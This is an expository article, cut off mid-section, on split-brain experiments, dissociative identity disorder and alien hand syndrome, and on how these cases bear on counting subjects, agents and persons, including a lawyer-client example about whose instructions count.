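# Split-brain patients and dissociative identity disorder as tests of who the person is

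## The two conditions and what is being counted

A split-brain patient is a person in whom surgeons have completely cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons perform this operation, called callosotomy, to limit epileptic seizures that drugs fail to control. Dissociative identity disorder (DID) is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who have two or more distinct identity states and gaps in memory. Medically the two conditions have little to do with each other. Philosophers, clinicians and lawyers discuss them together because in both, one human body can give conflicting answers to the same question or pursue conflicting goals, which makes it hard to say how many are answering.

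In the test behind the best-known split-brain finding, the patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen while an experimenter flashes a picture to the left of it. When the experimenter asks what he saw, the patient says he saw nothing, but his left hand then picks the correct object out of an array. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a version with a patient known as Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, but his spoken comments showed no insight into why.

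The classic case of DID is that of Chris Sizemore, whose psychiatrists, Thigpen and Cleckley, presented her in 1954 under the names of two identities, Eve White and Eve Black. (An identity, or alter, is one of the states that a person with DID reports or shows; the word does not imply a separate person.) *Dissociative Identity Disorder and the Law* (Kabene, Balkir Neftci and Papatzikis, 2022) retells how Eve Black once broke the rules by wandering off through the woods to play with a tenant farmer's children, then left Eve White to take the punishment. Eve White had no memory of what Eve Black did, but Eve Black and the family remembered the outing. A more serious case is that of Juanita Maxwell, a hotel maid whom Florida police arrested in 1979 after someone had beaten and choked a guest to death. Maxwell struck people as gentle and calm, but an identity called Wanda Weston laughed as she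 admitted the killing.

### What the surgeon cuts

Whatever a person sees to the left of the point of gaze, with either eye, goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also handles touch and fine movement in the opposite hand, although de Haan and colleagues note that both hemispheres have some control over the upper arm. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, report that tests before surgery confirmed left-hemisphere speech in all four of their patients.

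When the corpus callosum is intact, the two hemispheres readily share what reaches either of them, so nobody would notice any of this. Because Joe's has been cut, the word "Texas" reaches only his right hemisphere, which controls the hand that draws the hat. His speech areas are in the left hemisphere and do not receive the word, so whatever he says about the drawing is at best a guess. Researchers call this a disconnection effect, a failure to use information given to one hemisphere when the task depends on the other.

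A callosotomy usually spares the smaller bridges between the hemispheres (the anterior, posterior and hippocampal commissures), and it leaves the brain stem intact. In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) argued that emotion crosses through the brain stem. In his tests, the feeling that a picture evoked in the right hemisphere helped the patient to guess aloud what the picture was, even though the image itself had not crossed. The surgeons of his Los Angeles patients had cut other forebrain commissures as well as the corpus callosum. Other surgeons have sometimes cut only part of the corpus callosum. Patients with these partial cuts form a separate group because they may not show the same effects. One patient whom Bekir and colleagues tested had kept about a centimetre at the rear end of the corpus callosum and showed no disconnection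 effects at all.

Sperry found the right hemisphere "largely mute" but able to follow spoken and printed words at a moderately high level. Patients could find an object by touch with the left hand when the examiner described it only as "a measuring instrument", and could spell short words with cut-out letters. Sperry reckoned that six months to a year after the operation, a patient without other major brain damage would usually pass unnoticed in a first conversation, or even in a routine medical examination. Patients report feeling unchanged, according to de Haan and colleagues. They add that nobody has systematically observed patients' lives outside the laboratory in much detail.

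### How psychiatrists define DID

DID involves no surgical incision, so it is defined by what patients report and what others observe. Spiegel (2025), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder*, a chapter of the MSD Manual for doctors, gives the criteria of the current American manual, DSM-5-TR, in plain words. The patient has two or more personality states or identities, with a substantial break in their sense of self and of being in charge of their actions. They also have gaps in memory for everyday events, important personal information and traumatic events, beyond what normal forgetting explains. The symptoms cause significant distress or impair social or working life. A clinician must also rule out other explanations, including epileptic seizures, alcohol, another psychiatric disorder, a broadly accepted religious or cultural practice and, in children, fantasy play.

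Under the World Health Organization's ICD-11 entry, *6B64 Dissociative identity disorder* (2026), each personality state has its own pattern of experiencing, perceiving and relating to the self, the body and the environment. At least two of the states repeatedly take "executive control of the individual's consciousness and functioning", for instance in parenting, at work or in response to a threat. Amnesia is typical under ICD-11, whereas DSM-5-TR requires it. ICD-11's *6B65 Partial dissociative identity disorder* (2025) covers people in whom one state normally runs daily life while others intrude with thoughts, feelings or movements.

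Dissociative identity disorder entered the American diagnostic manual in 1980 as multiple personality disorder (Pietkiewicz, Bańbura-Nowak and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder*) and kept that name until 1994 (*Unraveling the Layers*).

The wording of the criteria has also changed. ICD-10, the previous international classification, whose text Pietkiewicz and colleagues reprint, required at least two separate personalities within one individual, with only one showing at a time. ICD-11 starts instead from one individual with a disrupted identity. Although this wording suggests a count of one, it hardly settles the matter, because the key terms are left open. *Explanatory hypotheses of the ecology of new clinical presentations* objects that the ICD-11 definition relies on unexplained notions, including "identity", "personality state" and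 "agency". A psychiatrist can therefore apply the criteria correctly without having a view on whether Eve White and Eve Black were two people, or two of anything else.

Estimates of how common DID is depend heavily on who measures it and how. Spiegel puts it at about 1 to 1.5% of the general population in the United States, with men and women almost equally affected. Pietkiewicz and colleagues cite treatment guidelines that give 1 to 3%, and a review of studies in clinical settings with results from 0.4% to 14%. They note that the figures are lower in European studies and in studies that used diagnostic interviews with psychiatric in-patients. The number of recorded cases has also risen sharply, from fewer than 50 between 1922 and 1972 to 20,000 by 1990, according to Kabene and colleagues.

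Researchers disagree about what causes dissociative identity disorder. Spiegel names overwhelming childhood trauma as the most common cause, while ICD-10 warned of controversy over how far therapists or the surrounding culture produce it.

### Four things to count

"How many people are there?" combines several questions. The easiest is how many living human beings there are. For Joe, Sizemore and everyone else in this literature, the answer is one, since each is a single organism with one birth and one death.

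A subject of experience is whatever has a first-person point of view. De Haan and colleagues say a system has "subject unity" when all its experiences belong to one subject. They regard it as unsettled whether split-brain patients have subject unity, and they leave room for answers other than one subject or two.

An agent has goals and chooses actions that serve them. De Haan and colleagues mostly speak of "conscious agents", which combines this idea with the previous one, but the number of agents can differ from the number of subjects. They consider the possibility that a split brain contains two centres of experience that synchronise their behaviour. An observer who counted agents by their behaviour would then find only one, even though there were two subjects.

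A person, in the sense that matters to a court or a hospital, has rights and duties, and can own a house, make a binding promise or go to prison. Having this status is not the same as being a human being, having experiences or making plans. A company can own property and break a contract, but it is not a human being and presumably feels nothing. A newborn has rights and experiences, but no duties and few, if any, plans.

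The four counts differ in Sizemore's case. There was one human being. Eve Black seems to have had aims of her own, which is some reason to count two agents. The number of subjects is harder to settle because the amnesia ran one way. Eve Black was aware of what Eve White experienced, but not the reverse, and it is not obvious whether that makes two points of view or one with a part missing. Rights and duties are hard to assign separately, because anyone who punished Eve Black punished Eve White too. Kabene and colleagues raise the same difficulty for prison sentences. The usual solution is to treat the whole person, meaning the human being with all identities or both hemispheres, as one bearer of rights and duties. A court can decide to treat someone this way without knowing how many subjects there are.

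### Whose instructions count

Anyone who acts for someone else needs at least a working answer to the question of who that person is. A principal is the one an assistant, agent or professional acts for, and whose instructions count. A lawyer's client is a principal, and the user of an AI assistant usually is too.

Suppose a woman with DID phones her lawyer on Monday with instructions to sell her flat. On Thursday she calls again, gives a different first name, has no memory of Monday's call and says the flat must on no account be sold. If the lawyer has one principal, the woman may have changed her mind, and the later instruction replaces the earlier one. If there are two principals with an equal claim, Thursday's call does not cancel Monday's instruction. The lawyer then has two clients who disagree about a flat they share, and may have to refuse to act for either until they settle it. A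 third possibility is that the lawyer has one principal who cannot at present give a stable instruction, in which case the lawyer should wait and find out more. What the lawyer ought to do depends on how many are entitled to give instructions, which need not match the number of subjects or agents.

### Where the two conditions differ

In a split-brain patient, the two hemispheres can process different things at the same moment. Bekir and colleagues give the example of a patient who is shown "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports only "dog" and the left hand draws a fire, but neither response combines the words into "hot dog". In DID, the identities mostly take turns. Clinicians call a change of control a switch, and it often involves the host, the identity that is in control most of the time or uses the legal name. But identities also intrude on each other. Spiegel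 describes patients who feel like observers of their own speech and actions, or who sense that someone else wants to cry using their eyes.

The cause is also clearer in split-brain patients than in DID. A scan and the surgeon's report show which fibres a split-brain patient has lost. Spiegel cites evidence linking amnesia in DID to a smaller volume in part of the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory, but the diagnostic criteria do not include a scan, and the mechanism remains in dispute.

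The two conditions also differ in how much speech researchers have to work with. The right hemisphere can rarely speak, although Bekir and colleagues mention reports that it sometimes acquires speech years after surgery. Researchers therefore have to infer from pointing and drawing whether there is a second conscious subject. In DID, several identities talk, often fluently, and the listener has to decide how much their testimony proves, given that suggestion or pretence could produce some of it.

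The two hemispheres also seem to agree about who they are. When Sperry showed photographs to the right hemisphere alone, patients picked out themselves and their families and reacted with appropriate emotion and some humour. If there is a second subject in a split brain, it has the same name, relatives and past as the first. Identities in DID, by contrast, may differ in age, gender, preferences and even handwriting, as Kabene and colleagues note. So the split brain gives a clear physical reason to suspect two subjects, although no one claims to be the second, whereas DID patients present as several identities without such a physical division. Because the division in a split brain is physical, an experimenter can choose which hemisphere receives a picture and then watch which hand, or whether the voice, can answer. With DID, the experimenter has to ask for a switch and take the patient's word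 that it has happened.

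## Experiments on split-brain patients: one agent or two

Split-brain patients behave so normally that researchers at first had trouble finding out what the corpus callosum does. Roger Sperry studied the question at the California Institute of Technology, starting with cats and monkeys. According to *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today*, the animals also seemed normal after he cut the corpus callosum, so he had to design tasks that kept information in one hemisphere. He cut the crossing of the optic nerves too, so that each eye fed only one hemisphere. He could then train an animal through one eye and test it through the other. Surgeons leave that crossing intact in human patients, so each eye still feeds both hemispheres. Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga therefore had to use a picture's position in the field of view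 to direct it to one hemisphere.

### Testing one hemisphere at a time

The experimenter flashes each word or picture to one side of the patient's point of gaze. The flash has to end before the eyes can move, because a glance towards the picture would expose it to both hemispheres. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of an Italian patient known as DDC, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) showed shapes for 0.12 seconds. DDC rested his chin on a support while a camera tracked his eyes, and the researchers discarded any trial in which his gaze moved sideways by more than about 1.3 degrees. The experimenter who started each trial could not see the screen, and so could not give the answer away.

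The patient then answers aloud, with the right hand, or with the left hand. To test touch, an experimenter blindfolds the patient and puts an object in one hand. Bekir and colleagues also used a towel to muffle any sound that might identify the object.

The procedure is informative because it combines each side of the screen with each kind of answer. If the hemispheres work separately, the patient should succeed when the hemisphere that received the picture also controls the answer, as with a picture on the right and a spoken reply, or a picture on the left and a left-hand reply, and fail otherwise. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because neither the side nor the kind of answer predicts success by itself. The early patients seemed to show it. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a news release from the University of California, Santa Barbara, quotes the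 psychologist Michael Miller on a version with touch, in which a patient holding a comb in his left hand cannot say what it is but runs it through his hair when told to use it.

The argument for two agents depends on how much the left hand can do while the patient claims not to know what was shown. Volz, Hillyard, Gazzaniga and colleagues (2018) point out in a letter, *Unifying control over the body*, that patients can match a picture shown on the left with a spoken word or a related object, or remember it and compare it with a later one. They find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could think this well without being conscious.

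They also cite two experiments in which patients had an advantage over people with intact brains. In 1985 Holtzman and Gazzaniga showed two sequences of patterns, one on each side. The patients could remember both and match either with a later sequence, but the comparison group could not. In 1994 Luck and colleagues asked patients to find a target among other items. The patients were about twice as fast when the items were on both sides of the screen as when they were all on one side, while other people were no faster.

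Two searches running at once would explain these results, but they need not involve two agents. De Haan and colleagues observe that even a healthy brain runs many unconscious processes at once. This weakens the evidence for two agents from the search experiment more than from the memory experiment, because people usually do tasks like remembering a sequence and matching it later consciously.

### The left hemisphere's explanations

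An experimenter can also ask the patient why the left hand did what it did. In the standard example, which Wikipedia's article *Split brain* retells, a patient sees a chicken foot on one side and a snowy field on the other, and chooses the best match for each. He picks a chicken for the foot and a shovel for the snow. When someone asks about the shovel, he replies that it is for cleaning out the chicken coop. The speech areas had received the chicken foot but not the snow, and the explanation makes no use of snow. Gazzaniga calls the process behind such answers the left-hemisphere interpreter. (The patient usually linked with the story is P.S., whose left hand could also spell out replies to questions.)

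Bekir and colleagues saw something similar in TJ, a German patient with a complete cut. With her right hand she could not arrange four coloured cubes into a square, let alone copy a pattern, and after some effort she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and copied five of six patterns correctly and the sixth as a mirror image, which suggests that her vision was not the problem. However, she made only two attempts with her right hand, and Bekir and colleagues call the observation anecdotal.

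Such explanations weaken the argument for unity based on patients' reports that they feel unchanged. Someone who readily explains an act without knowing its cause might report this whether or not there was a second agent. Still, the patient treats the shovel as his own choice and gives a reason for it, rather than saying that somebody else picked it. Patients with intermanual conflict, in which one hand undoes what the other does, can feel quite differently about a hand.

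MacKay and MacKay tried to get the two hemispheres to communicate. According to de Haan and colleagues, the experimenters flashed a digit to the left of where Joe, the patient who drew the cowboy hat, was looking and had him guess it aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up for a higher number or down for a lower one, until he reached the right digit. A person who already knows a number doesn't need to guess it, so it seems that one agent was guessing and another answering. De Haan and colleagues offer another explanation, that Joe knew the digit all along but had trouble saying it, and the game helped him find the word.

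One way to separate the two readings is to ask for something easier than the digit's name. Someone who knows the digit but cannot find the word should still be able to say whether it is odd or even. Johnson (1980), in a thesis at Sperry's institute, tried such questions with four split-brain patients, and three could answer "yes" or "no", or "odd" or "even", about things on either side. So some information about the left-hand side reached speech in those patients. But choosing between two answers takes very little information, and a small signal from one hemisphere to the other could have supplied it.

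### Results that did not fit the classic pattern

De Haan and colleagues collect other awkward findings besides Johnson's. Most patients cannot say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right. Yet patients judge very accurately whether two tilted line segments on opposite sides of a gap would join up or run parallel. They can also tell whether two dots, one on each side, appear in succession so that they look like a single moving dot. Wherever something appears in the field of view, every patient tested so far can report that it appeared and where it was, aloud or with either hand. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they saw something but could not identify it.

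In an experiment by Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry, patients looked at composite faces that joined the left half of one face to the right half of another. When asked to pick out the matching face, they mostly went by the half on their left, whichever hand they used. When asked to name the face, they mostly went by the half on their right. The half they went by therefore depended on the task, whereas in the classic pattern the right hand would have chosen the half-face on the right.

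### Pinto's 2017 experiments

Yair Pinto, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues tested this possibility systematically in two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017, *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*). Pinto, Villa and colleagues later listed five tasks: noticing a stimulus, locating it, matching its orientation, labelling it and matching it with another picture. The stimuli were dots, simple shapes, tilted rectangles and pictures of objects. The patients completed a substantial number of trials in each condition, choosing among fixed options and answering by voice, with the left hand or with the right.

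As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare stimuli on opposite sides of the midline. But there was no interaction between the side of the stimulus and the way the patient answered. Performance depended on the side and hardly at all on the type of answer. De Haan and colleagues describe one patient who was much better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. This held even when he answered about a picture on the left aloud or with his right hand, which he should not have been able to do according to the textbook account.

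People sometimes guess correctly about things they do not consciously see, so above-chance answers alone might have shown only unconscious transfer. The 2017 study therefore also asked the patients how confident they were. On high-confidence trials, the kind of answer again made no difference. Pinto and his co-authors concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* (Pinto, de Haan and Lamme, 2017) named this the "conscious unity, split perception" model. De Haan and colleagues compare the experience it implies to that of one viewer watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

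Those results count strongly against the textbook rule that each hand can report only what appears on its own side, at least for these two patients. They are much weaker evidence for a single subject, since two subjects could coordinate the body's actions. The strength of the evidence for unity therefore depends on how information about a picture on one side reached a voice or hand on the other.

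### Three ways for information to get across

De Haan and colleagues mention the superior colliculus as one of the connections that a callosotomy spares. This midbrain structure receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. In a 2018 reply, Michael Corballis, Paul Corballis and two colleagues favoured this explanation, though Paul Corballis had co-authored Pinto's 2017 study. Volz and colleagues accept that a lower pathway might carry rough information about location, but it is not known whether it could carry enough to identify what a picture shows. If it can, the hemispheres of a split-brain patient remain partly connected, and unified behaviour is much less surprising.

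Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, so the right hemisphere might directly produce a right-hand answer about a picture on the left. Volz and colleagues describe a patient, J.W., who saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other. His left hand drew a bow and arrow, as though he had combined the words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", his left hand added a dog on top of the fire, apparently because the left hemisphere had also controlled that hand for part of the drawing. Pinto, Villa and colleagues reply that there is very little evidence that a hemisphere can control the fine movements needed for pointing with the hand on its own side. Volz and colleagues also concede that same-side control cannot explain spoken answers about pictures on the left.

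In **cross-cueing**, one hemisphere passes information to the other through behaviour, such as a tiny eye or face movement that an observer would miss. Volz and colleagues think that patients who have lived for years without a corpus callosum could become fast at this, because a driver, for example, needs to react with both hands to an obstacle on one side. Pinto, Villa and colleagues object that patients have no reason to develop this skill, since ordinary head and eye movements show both hemispheres the whole scene. They also estimate that cueing carries no more than about one bit, enough to choose between two options, whereas most of the 2017 tasks needed more.

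Earlier tests of a patient, L.B., suggest that the limit is higher if the patient has time. Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed single digits from 2 to 9 to the left of his gaze, and he named them correctly. Identifying one of eight digits takes three bits of information. His response time increased linearly with the size of the digit, and he said that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". When there were only two possible numbers, L.B. and another patient took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name a number on the left than one on the right. Volz and colleagues leave open whether the signal in L.B.'s case travelled through his muscles or by a route inside the brain.

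This gives a way to check Pinto's patients, since slower answers would suggest an indirect route. When they answered by hand about location, reaction times did not differ significantly between pairings within one hemisphere and pairings that crossed hemispheres. Volz and colleagues fairly object that the 2017 study gives no reaction times for the spoken answers, which same-side arm control cannot explain. They also say that the patient could say where a picture on the far side was but not what it was, as they would expect if he used simple cues. The 2017 study instead reports recognition of identity well above chance across the whole field of view, for every kind of answer.

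### Comparing and combining shapes

Pinto's finding is hard to explain, because if one agent can report a circle on the left and a circle on the right, it is unclear why he cannot say that they are the same. Pinto, Villa and colleagues investigated this question with DDC in 2023.

In the first experiment, DDC saw two shapes at once and said whether they matched. Over 144 trials, he did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side and no better than chance when they were on opposite sides. Yet he rated his confidence as high on 52% of the opposite-side trials and only 21% of the same-side trials. He also remarked that the task was much easier when the shapes lay around the centre.

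The researchers suggest that the corpus callosum normally joins the two halves of the scene automatically, and that DDC still trusts the result, unaware that this no longer happens. That may be right, but if so, high confidence is a poor sign that a patient is aware of what he needs to know, and the 2017 argument relied on confidence for that purpose. A defender of two agents could say that the speaking hemisphere gave a confident answer without the information it needed, much as the patient did with the shovel.

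The second experiment forced DDC to go step by step. A square or circle appeared on one side and disappeared. After a pause, a question mark or an "X" appeared on the same side or the other. DDC had to name the shape if he saw a question mark and answer "X" if he saw an "X". He was right on 80.8% of the trials with the two stimuli on opposite sides and 74.2% of those with both on the same side. On the trials with a question mark, where he needed to remember the shape, he was right 68.7% and 58.7% of the time, respectively. Pinto, Villa and colleagues conclude that conscious, deliberate processing remains unified, while automatic processing is split.

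Those last two figures call for some caution. A patient who saw the question mark but had no idea of the shape could ignore the "X" and guess, and would be right half the time. With at most 48 trials of each kind, 68.7% is only modestly better than chance, and 58.7% could easily be luck. The task also required very little communication between the hemispheres. DDC answered aloud, so on trials with stimuli on opposite sides his left hemisphere lacked only one bit of information, either which of two shapes had appeared or which of two marks. That is within the limit the researchers themselves set for cross-cueing. They answer that a patient would notice himself using such a strategy, and that none has mentioned one to them. L.B. did notice his, which supports their reply somewhat, but his strategy was much more laborious.

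### The German patients

The question was hard to settle partly because the debate relied on a small number of patients, many of them decades past their surgery. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto says the number of surviving patients is falling quickly. A group of adults who had recently had the operation in Bielefeld, Germany, therefore gave both sides new cases to consider.

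Bekir and colleagues gave bedside tests to three of the patients with complete cuts (NR, TJ and LJ) and to BT, the man who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the rear. Fernandez reports that BT's surgeon had meant to cut all the fibres but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. The table gives correct answers out of total trials in Bekir and colleagues' main tests. In the rows marked "crossed", the hemisphere that received the information did not control the answer.

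| Test | Route | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | Same hemisphere | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not done |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | Crossed | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not done |
| Show on the same hand where a touch fell | Same hemisphere | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show on the other hand where a touch fell | Crossed | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
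| Name an object in the right hand | Same hemisphere | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | Crossed | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The experimenters gave TJ only one object to name with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing in that hand. Her scores on the touch test rule out numbness.

The results fit the classic pattern overall, although the numbers are very small and NR's result is weaker than it looks. Bekir and colleagues count him as failing to name objects in his left hand, but he named three out of five, and four would have counted as a pass. They set the chance level at one in five because there were five objects, but a patient who did not know which objects to expect would do worse than that by guessing. NR's case is the least clear, partly because he had surgery only six months before the tests and his general intelligence was moderately impaired.

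Bekir and colleagues argue that their results count against unified control after a complete cut, and that cross-cueing may explain what Pinto saw. They also object to the lower pathways as an explanation, because all four of their patients had those pathways intact and only BT behaved as though his hemispheres were connected.

The comparison with Italy strengthens that objection in one respect. DDC's surgeons removed most of his anterior commissure, one of the smaller bridges in the forebrain, whereas the German patients kept theirs. Yet DDC showed more unity than they did. Time since surgery is the more obvious difference. The German patients with complete cuts were tested 6 to 34 months after surgery, while both of Pinto's patients were tested decades after it, according to *Discover*. The timing is consistent with two explanations: during those years the patients might have perfected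 their cues, or their remaining pathways might have taken over more of the work.

Brain scans show a similar contrast between complete and partial cuts. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured how closely activity in different brain areas rises and falls together. Coordination between the hemispheres was widely disrupted after a complete cut but largely intact after a partial one, even in the patient with one centimetre left. Miller, a co-author, told Fernandez that this patient's brain seemed to have rerouted signals, possibly across the remaining strip, during the six years since surgery. He suspects that most of this rerouting happens in the first year, and the team has begun to follow patients over time to find out.

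Coordinated activity does not prove that the hemispheres are communicating, however. In the conference poster *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, while they watched 15 minutes of film. Coordination between the hemispheres was higher across many areas during the film than at rest. Two hemispheres that receive the same film will respond to the same events at the same moments, as two people in a cinema would. A shared environment may therefore help keep a split-brain patient's behaviour unified.

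The bedside tests leave open whether the German patients would have passed Pinto's tests. Miller has since reported that some of them took a computerised version of the 2017 task with eye-tracking, and that it gave no indication of unified control. So far this claim appears only in a conference abstract, from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society session *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), which gives neither scores nor the number of patients. If a full paper confirms this, Pinto's result will look much less like a general fact about the split brain and more like a feature of particular patients, perhaps those with many years of practice. At the same session, de Haan repeated the 2017 findings with a slightly softer conclusion. The 2017 conclusion was that the operation "does not create" two conscious perceivers, and de Haan now said that it "does not necessarily create"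 two conscious agents.

### What theories of consciousness predict

The dispute matters outside split-brain research because leading theories of consciousness imply different numbers of conscious subjects in a split-brain patient.

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi (Φ). A conscious subject exists wherever phi reaches a local maximum. In an intact brain, phi is higher for the two hemispheres together than for either alone, so there is one subject. If enough of the connections are cut, phi for the pair drops below the values for the separate hemispheres, and there should then be two subjects. According to Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who spoke at the 2026 session, the theory implies that as the surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, at some moment severing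 a few more fibres must turn one mind into two.

Koch takes BT's case as support, since the strip that BT kept connects regions at the back of the brain, where Koch's version of the theory locates everyday experience. BT's results fit, but Bekir and colleagues observed BT's behaviour, and Pinto's critics do not accept that unified behaviour shows a single mind in DDC. Anyone who accepts this inference for BT but not for DDC needs a reason to treat them differently, and the scans may be the best one available. De Haan and colleagues report that some people doubt the two-subject view for another reason, which is that it seems to imply that both hemispheres were already separately conscious before the operation. Koch's account answers this objection, because if a subject can divide, the hemispheres need not have been separately conscious beforehand.

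Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely from a central hub, mainly in the frontal regions. De Haan and colleagues note that the theory is not very explicit about split brains, but each hemisphere has its own frontal hub, so the theory seems to predict two conscious agents after a complete cut. BT is slightly hard for the theory to explain, because he lost the direct links between those frontal regions. The rerouting that Miller suspects would remove this difficulty.

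Recurrent processing theory, developed by Pinto's co-author Victor Lamme, separates consciousness from attention and from the ability to report, and it allows one subject to have experiences that are not connected with each other. De Haan and colleagues give the example of healthy people following several moving objects on both sides of a screen. Each hemisphere tracks only the objects on one side, yet the person seems to experience them all. A split-brain patient might be an extreme case of this, with one consciousness and a badly divided ability to report it.

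This theory fits Pinto's findings, but it could also fit the classic findings, because it treats a failure to report as weak evidence about experience. That makes it hard to refute with experiments of the kind described so far. The other two theories are easier to refute. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) presents split-brain patients as a direct challenge to both. That challenge holds only if patients with no working route between the hemispheres do have one subject.

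### A free choice in each hemisphere

De Haan and colleagues' 2020 review is unusual because Pinto and Volz both signed it, as did the philosophers Tim Bayne and Elizabeth Schechter, who disagree about how many subjects a split-brain patient has. The existing evidence could not settle the question, so the group proposed new experiments.

One group of proposed experiments would test whether the right hemisphere is fully conscious. Researchers could play a person several tones and look for a brain response to an unexpected one. A low tone after three high ones produces this response even in people with reduced consciousness. But if that four-tone sequence is repeated several times and then ends on a high tone instead, only a fully conscious person's brain responds to the change in pattern. If a disconnected right hemisphere did not respond to it, the case for a second subject would weaken considerably.

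De Haan and colleagues also propose a direct test of the number of agents. An experimenter asks the patient to choose freely among four options and to show the choice by imagining something specific to that option. A scanner then reads the choice from each hemisphere separately, at the same moment. The patient does not answer by speaking or pointing because both hemispheres may contribute to a single movement, which would hide any disagreement between them.

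One agent makes one choice, so the two readings should agree. Two agents who choose independently, with no favourites among the four options, would agree only a quarter of the time. Errors in real scans would reduce this difference but not eliminate it. Suppose the scanner identifies the option correctly 70% of the time in each hemisphere, and its mistakes are random. With one agent, both readings would be correct on 49% of trials and wrong in the same way on another 3%, so they would agree on 52%. With two independent agents, they would still agree on 25%. A hundred trials would be plenty to tell the two cases apart.

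Earlier experiments show that the hemispheres can process information separately, but parts of a healthy brain do this too. In this experiment, each hemisphere would have to settle a question that has no correct answer, and only something that can make choices could do that. If the hemispheres' choices were persistently unrelated, it would be very hard to maintain that there was a single agent. De Haan and colleagues go further and say that independent conscious decisions would seem to rule out a unified mind.

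Agreement would be harder to interpret. Two hemispheres with the same past may well share favourites, and two agents could coordinate their answers by cross-cueing or through lower pathways. An experimenter could reduce the first problem by using options that nobody has reason to prefer, and could check how often each hemisphere picks each option. The right hemisphere would also have to understand a fairly complicated instruction. De Haan and colleagues believe that many patients could do this, but TJ's left hand followed only 4 of 12 spoken commands, although it copied all 9 gestures that the experimenter showed her.

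## Case reports of hands and hemispheres with opposing goals

Some patients' hands oppose each other at home, even though no experimenter is sending the hemispheres different information. One hand shuts a drawer that the other has just opened, or pulls off the trousers that the other is pulling on. Neurologists call this intermanual conflict, or diagonistic dyspraxia. It seems to show that the hemispheres want different things, which would be a better reason to count two agents than the differences in knowledge that laboratory tests mostly show.

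Doctors had reported such symptoms by 1907, according to *Diagonistic Apraxia*, but Andrew Akelaitis named them. His *Studies on the Corpus Callosum* (1945) described two people with epilepsy whose actions seemed to conflict with what they wanted to do. Surgeons had cut one patient's corpus callosum partially and the other's completely. Akelaitis concluded that psychological factors played a major part in one case and that the other patient probably had an unusual form of epilepsy. He did not attribute either patient's behaviour to the surgery.

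It is hard to say how common these conflicts are. *Interhemispheric relationships* reports that Akelaitis examined more than two dozen patients with partial or complete cuts and found no consistent neurological or psychological fault that he could attribute to the operation. If his two patients with conflicting actions belonged to that series, fewer than one in ten had the problem. His tests were not very sensitive, since they missed the disconnection effects that Sperry later found, but behavior as visible as one hand undressing the patient would be hard to overlook.

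The conflict appears mainly soon after surgery. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller (1998), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*, mention a patient who put groceries into a cart with one hand and returned them to the shelf with the other. They say such behaviour becomes less frequent with time because each hemisphere can block the other's responses, so that whichever is better at a task can take it over.

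### The callosal, frontal and posterior forms

Intermanual conflict is one kind of alien hand syndrome, in which a hand makes complex, seemingly purposeful movements that the patient did not intend. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) reviews case reports published since 2010 and divides the syndrome into three forms.

The callosal form of alien hand syndrome follows damage to the corpus callosum, and one hand (typically the non-dominant one) interferes with the other. In the frontal form, the dominant hand usually grasps things and cannot let go, or uses whatever tool is within reach. The damage in these patients often includes the supplementary motor area, which helps plan and start movements. The posterior form follows damage further back in the brain. The arm may float upwards or the fingers writhe, and the patient may feel that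 the limb is foreign.

The frontal form is a more useful comparison than a floating arm, which gives no impression that something in the patient wants it raised. A hand that uses a tool correctly does look purposeful, but it does this even when using the tool makes no sense, apparently because the tool is there. A movement can therefore look purposeful without a second agent behind it.

The callosal cases in the review lasted from four days, in a case that followed a stroke, to two years. The two-year case involved a 37-year-old man whose left hand took back a plate or money that his right hand had just put down. He responded by wrestling with the left hand or sitting on it. Another man called his left hand "evil" after it pushed away a cup he was trying to drink from, though he recognised the hand as his own.

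These durations come from cases that someone chose to publish, so they may not be typical. The review's total of 72 cases is too high, since its table appears to include at least five patients twice. One of them, a 77-year-old woman whose episode lasted half an hour, appears under both the posterior and frontal forms.

### Rival goals and released movements

*Alien Hand, Restless Brain* (Ridley, Beltramone and colleagues, 2016) sets out the two main explanations for a hand that undoes what the other hand does. One is that the hemisphere controlling the hand has a rival goal, which is sensible in itself, and the movement feels alien because the intention does not reach the rest of the patient's brain.

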